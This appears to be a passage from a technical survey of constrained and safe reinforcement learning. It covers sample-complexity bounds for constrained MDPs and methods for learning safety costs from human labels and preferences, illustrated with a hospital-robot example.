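Suppose each of the hospital robot's episodes has ten steps, so the total cost lies between 0 and 10. If the episodes are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average of $n$ totals is too low by $w$ or more to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2nw^2}{H^2}\Big).$$

For $H=10$ and $w=0.5$, this probability falls to 5% at $n=600$. If the robot's average cost over 600 episodes is 7.2, we can be 95% confident that its expected cost is below 7.7, and therefore within a limit of 8. A margin of 0.25 would take about 2,400 episodes. The number of episodes needed doesn't depend on how many states there are or how complicated the policy is.

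A useful test also has to pass policies that really are safe. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) contains a lemma for this direction. If a candidate's true cost is $\xi$ below each of $m$ limits, its measured averages are all at least $\xi/2$ below them with probability $1-\delta$ after

$$n=\frac{2H^2}{\xi^2}\log\frac m\delta$$

samples, where $H$ is the width of the range of values. For one limit and $\xi=1$, this is again 600 episodes. The robot's test therefore passes a policy that is 1 below the limit with 95% probability, and fails any policy above the limit with the same probability. A policy only 0.2 below the limit would usually fail, although it is safe. With ten limits, the number rises to 1,060.

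These figures hold for a policy that the engineers chose before the test. If they test 100 policies that are all slightly above the limit, about five could pass by luck. To be 95% confident in all 100 results, they need 1,521 episodes for each policy. If they pick a policy because it looked safe in earlier data, they have to test it on new episodes.

For a per-step limit, the tester can count the episodes in which any step exceeds the limit. If one episode in 1,000 contained a violation, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 episodes would be $0.999^{3000}$, or just under 5%. So after about 3,000 episodes without a violation, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A single violation during the test raises the requirement to about 4,700 episodes. Hoeffding's inequality is a poor tool for rare events and would require 1.5 million episodes even with no violations.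 A robot that runs 50 episodes a day would need two months to complete 3,000, and at that pace a rate of 1 in 1,000 means one violation every 20 days on average.

### Relaxed and strict feasibility

An agent can't test every policy to find a good one, since 1,000 states and 10 actions give $10^{1000}$ deterministic policies alone. Instead, it estimates the dynamics once and uses that model to evaluate any policy. The bounds below assume the cost is known and give the amount of data needed to learn the dynamics.

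Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy within the cumulative limit, and $J_r$ the expected total reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the returned policy $\hat\pi$ must satisfy

$$J_r(\hat\pi)\ge J_r(\pi^*)-\varepsilon$$

and one of two conditions on cost. Relaxed feasibility allows $J_c(\hat\pi)\le b+\varepsilon$, while strict feasibility requires $J_c(\hat\pi)\le b$. Both apply only to the policy the agent returns at the end, so it may break the limit while it learns.

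The Slater margin is the distance between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve:

$$\zeta=b-\min_\pi J_c(\pi).$$

If the limit is 8 and the most cautious policy has a cost of 7, then the margin is $\zeta=1$. When there are several limits, one policy must satisfy all of them, so *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines $\zeta$ as the largest margin by which a single policy can stay below every limit.

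In *Learning with Safety Constraints*, HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020) gave early bounds for relaxed feasibility with finitely many states and actions. One of their algorithms uses a generative model, a simulator that samples a next state for any state-action pair the agent requests. The other learns online from whole episodes. Both put a confidence interval around every transition probability, then search jointly over policies and all dynamics consistent with these intervals. Searching with only the best estimate of the dynamics could fail, because the limit may be impossible to meet in the estimated model even if some policy meets it in reality.

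Ignoring logarithmic factors, the first algorithm needs $|S|^2|A|H^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples and the second $|S|^2|A|H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The number of constraints appears only inside a logarithm, so for a grid of nine squares with four actions, ten steps, $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\delta=0.05$, going from 1 constraint to 100 adds only 28% to the first bound. But the full bound with one constraint is 26 billion samples, which is far too many for such a small grid. Bounds like this show how the need for data grows, but are much less useful for planning an experiment. In simulations on small grids, both algorithms reached the optimal reward. The online algorithm did better with fewer samples, which HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues attribute to its more frequent visits to important state-action pairs.

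### A constraint that costs almost nothing

The factor $|S|^2$ came from the proof. Without constraints, an agent can find the best action in each state by working backwards from the end, and the analysis can use this. The best policy under a cumulative constraint can't be found this way, so HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues required estimates that are accurate for all policies at once.

In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) reduced the factor to $|S|$. Their algorithm repeatedly solves an unconstrained problem with reward $r-\lambda c$, raising $\lambda$ if the resulting policy exceeds the cost limit in the estimated model and lowering it otherwise. After many rounds, it returns a random mixture of all the policies. Since $\lambda$ takes values on a finite grid, the estimates only have to be accurate for finitely many unconstrained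 problems.

With a generative model, this takes

$$\frac{|S||A|H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples under relaxed feasibility, up to logarithms. Vaswani and colleagues discount later rewards and costs, so $H$ here stands for the effective horizon, the number of steps that matter after discounting. The bound matches the known lower bound for problems without any constraint. A small permitted violation thus makes the constraint almost free in terms of data.

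It remained open whether an agent that can't request arbitrary pairs could do as well. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, show that it can. Their agent needs $|S||A|H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for relaxed feasibility and

$$\frac{|S||A|H^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

for strict feasibility, even if the dynamics differ from step to step. It adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward and subtracts one from the cost, which is the reverse of an upper cost bound and encourages exploration. It also updates its model only when the number of visits to some pair has doubled, which keeps the number of different models small enough for the proof.

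The bound for relaxed feasibility again matches the lower bound for unconstrained problems. For strict feasibility, Liu, Li and Yang adapt a lower bound by Vaswani and colleagues from discounted to episodic problems. That bound is for learning with a generative model, or simulator. It also holds for online learning, because a simulator can generate whole episodes, so any online method that beat the bound would also beat it with a simulator.

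### Why strict feasibility needs more data

The strict bound is larger by a factor of $H^2/\zeta^2$. To make sure that estimation errors don't push the returned policy over the limit, the agent plans with a tighter limit, $b-\Delta$. Suppose the best policy costs exactly $b$ and the safest costs $b-\zeta$. Running the safest policy with probability $\Delta/\zeta$, and the best one otherwise, lowers the expected cost by $\Delta$. An episode's reward is at most $H$, so this mixture loses at most

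$$\frac{H\Delta}{\zeta}.$$

To keep the loss below $\varepsilon/2$, the agent sets the margin to $\Delta=\varepsilon\zeta/(2H)$. This margin prevents constraint violations only if the agent's cost predictions are accurate to within about $\Delta$. Under relaxed feasibility, accuracy of about $\varepsilon$ was enough. Since the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, the agent now needs more samples by a factor of order $H^2/\zeta^2$.

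| Slater margin $\zeta$ | Tightening $\Delta$ for $H=10$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | Factor $H^2/\zeta^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.125 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.0125 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 10,000 |

A better algorithm can't avoid this factor. Suppose the cost limit is 8. A fast policy has a reward of 10 and a cost of either 8 or 8.05, and a safe policy has a reward of 0 and a cost of 7.5. If the fast policy's cost is 8.05, the agent may run it with a probability of at most 0.909. An agent that can't distinguish the two cases must keep to this maximum probability in both, so it loses 0.91 of reward if the true cost is 8. If the safe policy's cost were 3, the agent would lose only 0.10 from the same uncertainty. Under relaxed feasibility with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the agent could return the fast policy whether its cost is 8 or 8.05.

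Vaswani and colleagues prove their lower bound with a family of problems that have identical rewards and costs and differ in a single transition probability, so the difficulty of these problems comes entirely from the dynamics. Their algorithm takes $\zeta$ as an input, but an agent can estimate $\zeta$ to within a factor of two from about $|S||A|H^3/\zeta^2$ additional samples.

### Choosing which pairs to sample

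These bounds grow with the number of state-action pairs. In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025) replace that number with $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. They assume a linear MDP, as in the work on SLUCB-QVI, but with a known reward and cost. Relaxed feasibility takes $d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ samples and strict feasibility takes $d^2H^6/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, where $H$ is again the effective horizon.

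With 10,000 pairs, five features and $H=10$, the relaxed bound is about 40 times smaller than the one without features. The advantage disappears at about 32 features, because the linear bound has an extra factor of $H$. Liu, Yang and Vaswani conjecture that their strict bound is optimal in $d$, $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$, but they have no lower bound for the strict case.

The agent can't sample every pair if there are infinitely many, so it needs a small set that represents the rest. Let $\rho(s,a)$ be the share of the samples that goes to each pair, and define

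$$G=\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)\phi(s,a)^\top,\qquad g(\rho)=\max_{s,a}\ \phi(s,a)^\top G^{-1}\phi(s,a).$$

A G-optimal design is the allocation with the smallest $g$. After $n$ samples, the matrix $A$ of the linear cost model is about $nG$, so the squared margin on the least certain pair is about $\beta^2g(\rho)/n$, which the design minimises. The average of $\phi^\top G^{-1}\phi$ over the sampled pairs is always $d$, so $g$ can't be smaller than $d$. Liu, Yang and Vaswani only require $g\le 2d$, which is possible with roughly $d$ different pairs.

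Suppose the hospital robot has three possible actions with features (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). If it divides its samples equally between the first two, $g$ is 4. If it divides them equally among all three, $g$ falls to 2, the minimum for two features, and the robot needs half as many samples for the same worst-case margin. But this design includes driving past a patient, which a robot on a real ward may not do until it has certified that action, so the method suits a simulator. Liu, Yang and Vaswani use it to sample next states, but the calculation also applies to cost readings.

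### Systems that never reset

A ventilation system that runs without breaks has no episodes, and its limit applies to the average cost per step over the long run. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, study this case with known costs and unknown dynamics. Two quantities replace the episode length. One, here called $W$, limits how much the starting state can affect the total reward or cost in the long run. The other, $B$, limits the expected time before the system settles into the states that it keeps returning to. The bounds are

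$$\frac{|S||A|(B+W)}{\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{|S||A|(B+W)}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

for relaxed and strict feasibility. The factor $H^2$ is missing from the second bound because $\zeta$ is now a margin per step. A margin of 1 over ten steps is 0.1 per step, so strict feasibility again takes 100 times as much data.

The user must supply values of $B$ and $W$ that hold for every deterministic policy, and the proof assumes a further condition on the variance. The lower bound with $W$ holds even for algorithms that choose their samples as they go, but the lower bound with $B$ holds only for algorithms that sample all pairs equally often. An algorithm that samples some pairs more often than others might therefore need fewer samples than the bound with $B$ suggests.

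The returned solution is again a mixture of policies, which draws one policy at the start and follows it forever. Its expected average cost is within the limit, but if it draws a policy whose average cost exceeds the limit, the system stays above the limit permanently.

### When safe episodes hide unsafe ones

Mixtures also affect how researchers count violations during learning. Liu, Li and Yang add up $J_c(\pi_k)-b$ over all episodes and only then replace a negative total with zero. An episode below the limit can therefore cancel one above it. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls this error cancellation, and distinguishes the signed sum from one that counts only the positive parts:

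$$\Big[\sum_k\big(J_c(\pi_k)-b\big)\Big]_+\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_k\big[J_c(\pi_k)-b\big]_+ .$$

The shortcut and detour from the first section have costs of 2 and 0, and the limit is 1. An algorithm that adjusts the penalty on cost keeps switching between the two routes. If it takes each one half the time, the signed differences from the limit (+1 and −1) sum to zero, and the random mixture of its policies meets the limit even though half of those policies exceed it.

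*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to these oscillations. Its algorithm rewards the policy for randomness and pulls the Lagrange multiplier towards zero, so that successive policies approach a single solution. The sum of the positive parts then grows more slowly than the number of episodes, even with unknown dynamics and noisy readings of reward and cost. In the paper's simulations in simple environments, methods without this change did not achieve this slower growth. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) also counts only positive parts, for agents that observe costs only at the state-action pairs they visit.

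Even the stricter count uses the expected cost of each episode's policy. If the robot tosses a coin before each episode to choose between the shortcut and the detour, every policy has an expected cost of 1 and the count is zero, but the robot still exposes patients to the shortcut in half of all episodes. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) obtains a bound without cancellation partly in this way, by replacing a fixed rotation of policies with a random draw. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues warn that individual runs could still trip the breakers in a power system. Algorithms that keep every episode's policy within the limit, such as the one in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026), prevent cancellation between episodes, but their limit also applies to expected cost.

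### What an unknown cost adds

Researchers often treat an unknown cost as a minor complication. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues call the extension to unknown costs straightforward, and Liu, Li and Yang call it easy. Vaswani and colleagues state that not knowing the rewards and costs for $K$ constraints adds only a factor of $\log(K+1)$.

This is correct if every visit to a pair returns a cost reading as well as a next state. After $n$ visits, the error in a pair's average cost is of order $1/\sqrt n$. An episode has $H$ steps, so these errors add at most about $H/\sqrt n$ to the error in a policy's total cost, and about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ readings per pair are enough to keep that contribution below $\varepsilon$. The bound for the dynamics is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples per pair, because a wrong prediction of the next state can affect all later steps. By the time the agent has learned the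 dynamics, it has about $H$ times as many cost readings as it needs.

The argument fails when most visits have no cost label. A robot can log its movements automatically, but a nurse may have to judge how risky each one was, and Chirra and colleagues note that labels for individual state-action pairs are expensive when people provide them. If only one visit in 1,000 is labeled, the error from the cost estimate is about 32 times larger than if every visit were. By the bounds above, estimating the cost becomes the bottleneck, instead of estimating the dynamics, once fewer than about one visit in $H$ has a label. For the hospital robot, that threshold is one visit in ten.

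Additional movement data can't make up for missing labels. In the first section, 185 readings were enough to estimate one pair's cost to within 0.1. For 95% confidence about all 10,000 pairs together, 645 readings of each are enough, or 6.45 million labels. If the robot knows the dynamics, it can then predict a ten-step total to within 1. Strict feasibility with $\zeta=1$ multiplies the number of labels by about 100. The matching lower bounds apply to the number of transitions when the cost is already known, so they don't establish how many labels are necessary.

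A linear cost model reduces the number of labels to order $d^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$, because $g$ is at most $2d$ and $\beta^2$ grows roughly in proportion to $d$. With five features, this is 400 times fewer labels than a table of 10,000 pairs requires. The G-optimal design also specifies which situations to show the nurse.

An agent can also learn the dynamics first and the cost later. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent explores without any reward for on the order of $|S|^2|A|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, times a power of $H$. It can then plan for any number of reward functions that the user supplies. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) gives a bound of $d^3H^6/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for linear problems. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) shows how to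 use such methods for constrained problems with negligible additional data. If the nurse's labels change the estimated cost, the robot can plan again without new exploration. But the robot has no way to avoid danger while it explores without a cost.

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, count the labels separately. After exploring, their agent asks a person about selected pairs. The number of questions is of order $H$ times the square of a measure of how complex the reward function can be, and it doesn't increase as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. This would be impossible with arbitrary noise, because estimating even a single pair's average more precisely takes more labels, so the result must rely on some restriction on the labels. It also concerns a reward without a constraint, and a strict limit would require more accurate predictions.

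Checking a policy takes far fewer labels than finding one. Suppose the robot picks a policy using a rough cost estimate and then runs it for 600 new episodes. If the nurse scores only one randomly chosen step per episode and multiplies the score by ten, the result still lies between 0 and 10 and has the correct mean, so 600 labels bound the policy's expected cost to within 0.5. This works only if her scores are correct on average.

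## Can the cost be learned from people's safety labels and preferences?

A nurse who watches the hospital robot can tell whether an action was safe, but she would struggle to decide whether to rate it 0.35 or 0.45. Chirra and colleagues cite earlier work in which people gave less consistent feedback when they had to use numbers. Methods that learn a cost from people therefore usually ask for a yes-or-no label or a choice between two episodes.

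A yes-or-no safety label gives less information than a reading of the cost. In the linear cost model, if the readings are 0.2 for driving along an empty corridor and 0.3 for standing near a patient, then driving past the patient costs 0.5, which is within the limit of 0.6. If the nurse only labels the first two actions safe, they could each cost 0.35, and driving past the patient would then cost 0.7, which is over the limit. Asking her about the same two actions again adds no information.

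### Acting only where every candidate agrees

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) introduces SABRE, an algorithm that learns from safety labels on single state-action pairs. The agent must satisfy the safety constraint at every step, including during training, and both the safety function and the dynamics are unknown. It starts with a policy it knows to be safe, such as standing still, and a set of candidate classifiers, each of which marks every state-action pair as safe or unsafe. Between episodes, the agent can ask a person to label any action in a state it has already observed.

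After each answer, the agent discards the classifiers that gave a different label. It uses only policies that all the remaining classifiers label safe, and it asks about pairs that they label differently. Unlike the agents in earlier sections, it can learn about an action without taking it. For example, a robot on a fixed track can pass a patient at only one distance or not at all, but it could stop in front of the patient and ask whether passing is safe.

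Suppose that driving past a patient is safe beyond 2 metres. The robot knows only that it is unsafe at 0 metres and safe at 4, so every cut-off distance in between is a candidate. It meets patients at random distances in this range. If the nurse calls 3 metres safe and 1.5 metres unsafe, the robot needs to ask only about distances between those two from then on. After 800 encounters it will have asked about 13 questions on average and narrowed the gap to about a centimetre. After 8,000 encounters the gap is about a millimetre, and the number of questions has risen only to about 18. (SABRE asks its questions in batches, so it would need somewhat more.)

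The robot in this example happens to meet patients at all distances, but in general an agent that pursues its task may rarely visit the states on which the classifiers disagree. SABRE therefore temporarily replaces the task reward with a reward of 1 for each visit to such a state. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm optimizes this reward, choosing only among policies known to be safe, and SABRE asks for labels on the disputed pairs that the agent encounters. SABRE updates the set of safe policies $H$ times, once for each step of an episode, because each update settles the safety of one more step. The agent then returns to the task reward. Only the reinforcement learning algorithm depends on the dynamics, and it must be able to find a nearly optimal policy for any reward.

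Up to smaller logarithmic factors, the number of labels is at most of order

$$|A|\,H^2\,d_\Pi\,d_\theta^2\,d_{\mathrm{VC}}\,\log\frac1\varepsilon\,\log\frac1\delta .$$

Here $d_\Pi$ is the number of policies needed to cover everything that safe policies visit, and $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$ measures how rich the set of classifiers is. The factor $d_\theta$ limits how much disagreement can remain among classifiers that are all close to the truth. The number of episodes grows at least as fast as $H^4/\varepsilon$, so reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the bound on episodes by at least ten but only doubles the bound on labels.

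Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small problem with five steps per episode, where the agent learns the safety rule faster on a path with low rewards. The true safety rule was among the candidate rules. SABRE took the low-reward path first and ended with a nearly optimal policy. In 7,000 episodes it took no unsafe actions and asked for labels on about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered, which is about 70 labels if each step counts as one pair.

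SABRE's safety guarantee holds with certainty, unlike the high-probability guarantees in earlier sections, but only if the candidates include the true safety function and every label is correct. Suppose the nurse mistakenly labels 1.2 metres safe. The robot then discards the true cut-off of 2 metres, treats 1.5 metres as safe and never asks about it again. If 2% of labels are wrong, the chance of at least one error in 70 labels is 76%, although not every error is dangerous.

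### Which step made the episode unsafe?

When people label whole episodes, the agent has to work out which step made an episode unsafe. Suppose the nurse has labelled 1,000 episodes. The robot squeezed past an occupied bed in 200 of them, and she labelled exactly those 200 unsafe. It also crossed the lobby in half of all episodes, regardless of where it went next. It always has to go through a ward door to reach the bed.

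| State | Safe episodes with this state | Unsafe episodes with this state | Share safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing past the bed | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Lobby | 400 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Ward door, if it only ever led to the bed | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Ward door, if it also appeared in 100 safe episodes | 100 | 200 | 0.33 |
| Ward door, if it also appeared in 300 safe episodes | 300 | 200 | 0.60 |

The lobby appears in unsafe episodes at the base rate of 20%, so nothing suggests that it is dangerous. But if the robot never goes through the door without squeezing past the bed, the door appears in unsafe episodes at the same rate as the bed. More episodes of the same kind don't help, because the robot's policy and the layout of the ward make the two occur together. To separate their effects, the robot has to go through the door without then squeezing past the bed.

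Chirra and colleagues built Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF) to learn costs from safety labels on segments or whole episodes. Each state-action pair has a cost of 0 or 1, and the limit on total cost is known. If $p(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a pair is safe, a segment is safe with probability $\prod_t p(s_t,a_t)$. Fitting this product directly fails for long segments. Even if every $p$ is 0.99, the product over 1,000 steps is 0.00004, and in their test the gradients soon vanished or exploded.

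RLSF therefore uses a simpler surrogate loss. Each step inherits the label of its segment, and a neural network learns to classify the steps one at a time. The best possible fit is the share in the last column of the table,

$$p(s,a)=\frac{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)}{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)+n_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a)},$$

where the two counts are the pair's appearances in safe and unsafe segments. The estimated cost is 1 if this share is below one half, and 0 otherwise. RLSF would thus call the door unsafe if it appeared in 100 safe episodes and safe if it appeared in 300.

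A safe episode contains no unsafe states, so a single safe episode that includes the door shows that the door is safe. The surrogate loss doesn't use this fact, so the estimated cost can be too high. It is never too low if the labels are correct, every state appears in the labelled data and the network fits perfectly. In that case, a policy that satisfies the limit under the estimated cost also satisfies it under the true cost.

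The overestimate can be large when violations are common. If each step has a 1% chance of being unsafe, more than half of 69-step segments contain an unsafe step. A harmless state that appears in segments at random would be in more unsafe segments than safe ones, and RLSF would classify it as unsafe. In the driving tests, an untrained agent was so dangerous that nearly every long segment would have been unsafe, so Chirra and colleagues used labels on single steps instead.

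To save labels, RLSF shows the evaluator only novel episodes, those with enough states unlike any already shown. The number of questions falls as the agent meets fewer new states. In a comparison with about 2,000 questions per method, choosing episodes by novelty worked better than choosing them at random or by the network's uncertainty.

In another test, Chirra and colleagues learned a cost from a simple robot that can only turn and move forwards or backwards, leaving out everything specific to its body. They then used this cost, without new labels, to train a four-legged robot. The four-legged robot had similar costs to one trained with the true cost, but somewhat lower returns. A learned cost can therefore remain useful when the dynamics change.

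### When the limit is unknown too

RLSF requires the limit on total cost as an input. TraCeS (Low and Kumar, 2025) removes this requirement and learns only from labels that show whether an episode's total cost stayed within a hidden limit.

TraCeS first tried to estimate the cost and the limit separately, but many combinations explained the labels equally well. For example, if the estimated limit and the estimated total cost both rise by 5, the prediction doesn't change. The final method avoids this problem by predicting, after every step, the probability that the episode so far is safe. Each step's score is the factor by which this probability changes.

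Suppose the probability after each of four steps is 0.98, 0.98, 0.49 and 0.49. The scores are 0.98, 1, 0.5 and 1, so the third step accounts for nearly all of the drop. The negative logarithms of the scores (0.02, 0, 0.69 and 0) add up like costs, and the agent has to keep their expected total below $-\log 0.9\approx0.105$. Without discounting, this would keep the model's predicted share of safe episodes at 90% or higher. TraCeS discounts later steps, which loosens the constraint, so even a perfect model would not guarantee 90%.

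TraCeS's scores depend on what happened earlier in the episode. In the tests, each violation had a cost of 1 and the hidden limit was 25. The blame typically peaked when the running total reached 25, even though that violation was no worse than the first. TraCeS has therefore learned when an episode goes over this particular limit, and a stricter limit would probably need new labels.

The table compares results from the two original studies on simulated robots. In the Circle tasks, the robot must stay between two boundaries, and in the others it must keep to a speed limit. The values in parentheses are for PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that is given the true cost and adjusts a penalty on it.

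| Task | RLSF: labelled episodes | RLSF: unsafe steps (limit 0) | TraCeS: labelled episodes | TraCeS: total cost (hidden limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 890 | 1.9% (0.4%) | 5,830 | 16.2 (21.5) |
| Car Circle | 1,063 | 0.54% (0.84%) | 4,005 | 11.3 (23.5) |
| HalfCheetah | 4,113 | 0.06% (0.42%) | 2,749 | 22.4 (2.1) |
| Hopper | 1,925 | 0.29% (0.19%) | 2,993 | 17.1 (29.1) |
| Walker2d | 4,170 | 0.05% (0.16%) | 5,735 | 24.1 (10.3) |

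Low and Kumar report total costs rather than violation rates. If their episodes were as long as those of Chirra and colleagues, TraCeS took unsafe actions on about 3.2% of steps in Point Circle and 2.2% in HalfCheetah. These rates are higher than RLSF's, but TraCeS was allowed 25 violations per episode, while RLSF was allowed none. RLSF's 1.9% in Point Circle still amounts to nine or ten unsafe steps per episode, so its theoretical guarantee didn't hold for the trained agent.

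The average cost of TraCeS stayed within the hidden limit in all 12 tasks of the study. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in several of them even though it was given the cost, so some violations come from the training algorithm rather than the cost estimate. When Low and Kumar ran RLSF themselves and gave it the limit, it used fewer labelled episodes than TraCeS in two of eight tasks and more in the other six. They had pre-trained both methods on an existing dataset with scripted labels, and they don't state whether the counts include those labels.

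RLSF's harder tasks needed far more feedback. In the Goal and Push tasks, the robot touches small obstacles so briefly that Chirra and colleagues used a separate label for every step. Point Goal took 7,892 episodes of 1,000 steps, or 7.9 million labels. A script provided the labels; a person spending one second on each would need about 2,200 hours. Chirra and colleagues list the need for step-level feedback as a limitation.

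### Choosing which cases to label

SABRE collects labels for state-action pairs on which its classifiers disagree, RLSF for episodes with new states, and TraCeS for the episodes where its prediction is most uncertain. TraCeS did about as well with these labels alone as with labels on every episode. All three may still collect labels for states that no good policy would visit.

Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, tackle this problem for rewards. Their agent has a fixed log of states, actions and next states, and can buy reward labels for a small part of it. It estimates the reward by ridge regression and subtracts a margin, as one would add a margin to a cost. The reward it loses compared with the best policy is at most

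$$\text{(a term for the log)}+2\beta H\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\|\phi(s,a)\|_{A^{-1}}^2\big]},$$

where the average is over the pairs that the best policy $\pi^*$ visits and $H$ is the effective horizon. The first term depends on how well the log reveals the dynamics, and labels can't change it. They can only reduce the second term, and only if they reduce uncertainty about pairs that the best policy uses.

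The agent doesn't know the best policy, so the method, SURE, uses the current policy to estimate which entries in the log lead towards valuable states. It multiplies this estimate by a measure of uncertainty and selects the entry with the highest product for labelling. On a problem with 48 states that satisfied all the assumptions, SURE needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the return achievable when every reward is known, while random selection needed 132. On the HalfCheetah running task, SURE needed labels for 0.71% of the states to reach that level, compared with 2.49% for selection by uncertainty alone and 7.06% for random selection.

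This rule must be changed to work for safety costs. An agent that uses an upper cost bound already avoids pairs with little data, and it gains nothing from a label on a pair whose bound is within a per-step limit. The most useful labels are for pairs that the agent has not yet certified but would use if they were safe.

### Comparing two answers from a language model

Evaluators of language models often see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. If they pick the more harmful answer, the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of such choices, predicts that they choose answer 1 with probability

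$$\frac{e^{c_1}}{e^{c_1}+e^{c_2}},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two answers. One can then fit a cost function that makes the observed choices as likely as possible. If the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action, an episode has only one step, and there are no dynamics to learn.

When evaluators only pick the better answer, their choices mix judgments of helpfulness and harm. Dai and colleagues separated the two in 2024 with a method called Safe RLHF. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) describes the method as learning a reward function and a constraint function from different types of preference labels. Developers can then train the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the estimated cost within a limit. As with the lane changes in the first section, comparisons don't show where that limit lies, so some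 answers also need a yes-or-no safety label.

Chittepu and colleagues followed in 2025 with a version that has high-confidence safety constraints, which allow for estimation error by applying the limit to an upper bound on the average cost. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.1, and 2,000 sampled answers have an average cost of 0.08. By Hoeffding's inequality, the 95% upper bound is about 0.107, so the model fails the test. With 3,750 answers and the same average, it would just pass.

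This margin covers only sampling error. If the costs come from a learned cost model that misses one kind of harm, a larger sample won't fix that. The same problem arises with prompts unlike the training data. If the cost model misses all harm in 10% of the prompts after release, the true average cost could be up to 0.1 higher than the estimate, almost four times the margin in the example. Chirra and colleagues found a related weakness in control tasks, where their network classified steps less accurately in novel episodes than in familiar ones.

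### A shared concern for safety among people with different goals

Lin and Brown ask what can be learned about safety from people who have different preferences and don't label safety separately. They assume that each person's score for an episode is a personal part minus a penalty $K$ for every unsafe step, where $K$ is the same for everyone. If an episode has $L$ steps and the personal part is at most $m$ per step in absolute value, the personal parts of two episodes can differ by at most $2Lm$. If $K$ is larger than $2Lm$, everyone prefers every safe episode to every unsafe one. A single reward model trained on unlimited data from the whole crowd will then also rank every safe episode above every unsafe one.

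However, the model also learns the majority's other preferences. Suppose 80% of people rank three safe routes A, B, C and the other 20% rank them C, B, A, while everyone puts an unsafe route last. With unlimited data, a single reward model ranks routes by how often they win comparisons. A beats B and C 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and all three always beat the unsafe route, so the model ranks them A, B, C, unsafe. If a developer adds this model's output to the reward for a new task that requires route C, it discourages the unsafe route but also pushes the agent towards A.

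Lin and Brown avoid this by not extracting a cost function. Their method infers groups of people with similar preferences and learns a skill for each group, meaning a policy that the group would like. For a new task, a second policy switches between the skills to collect as much task reward as possible. Since every group avoids unsafe steps, the combined policy should avoid them too. It provably does if the data are unlimited and each skill is optimal. Otherwise, the bound on violations grows with how far the skills are from optimal.

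The team tested two versions on six simulated control tasks with computer-generated preferences. On average, the two versions caused 2% and 3% of the violations of an agent that ignored safety, and collected 92% and 93% of the reward of an agent that knew the true penalty. Adding a single reward model with equal weight gave 5% of the violations and 82% of the reward. Preferences about safety alone, as in Safe RLHF, worked best, with 1% of the violations and 104% of the reward, so it is still worth asking separate questions about safety where possible. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the preferences at random, violations rose while the task reward hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only the reward would not have noticed the increase.

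They also ran a small language test with one query and three categories of answer, each with safe and harmful versions. The agent chose between two given answers. Their method never chose a harmful answer when it could avoid one, and its reward was 0.75. An agent that ignored safety had a reward of 0.95 and an average cost of 0.24. Because the test used only one query, it doesn't show how the method would perform on new prompts.

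### What a label costs and what it guarantees

| Method | What the person judges | What one answer reveals | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABRE | One action in one state | Whether that action is safe | No unsafe actions, if the labels are correct and the candidates include the truth |
| RLSF | A segment or an episode | Whether any step in it was unsafe | No underestimate of the cost, if the labels are correct, cover every state and the network fits perfectly |
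| TraCeS | An episode | Whether its total cost exceeded the hidden limit | Accurate predictions only as the data grow without limit |
| Crowd preferences | Two episodes | Which one this person prefers overall | No unsafe steps, if everyone puts safety first, the data are unlimited and the skills are optimal |

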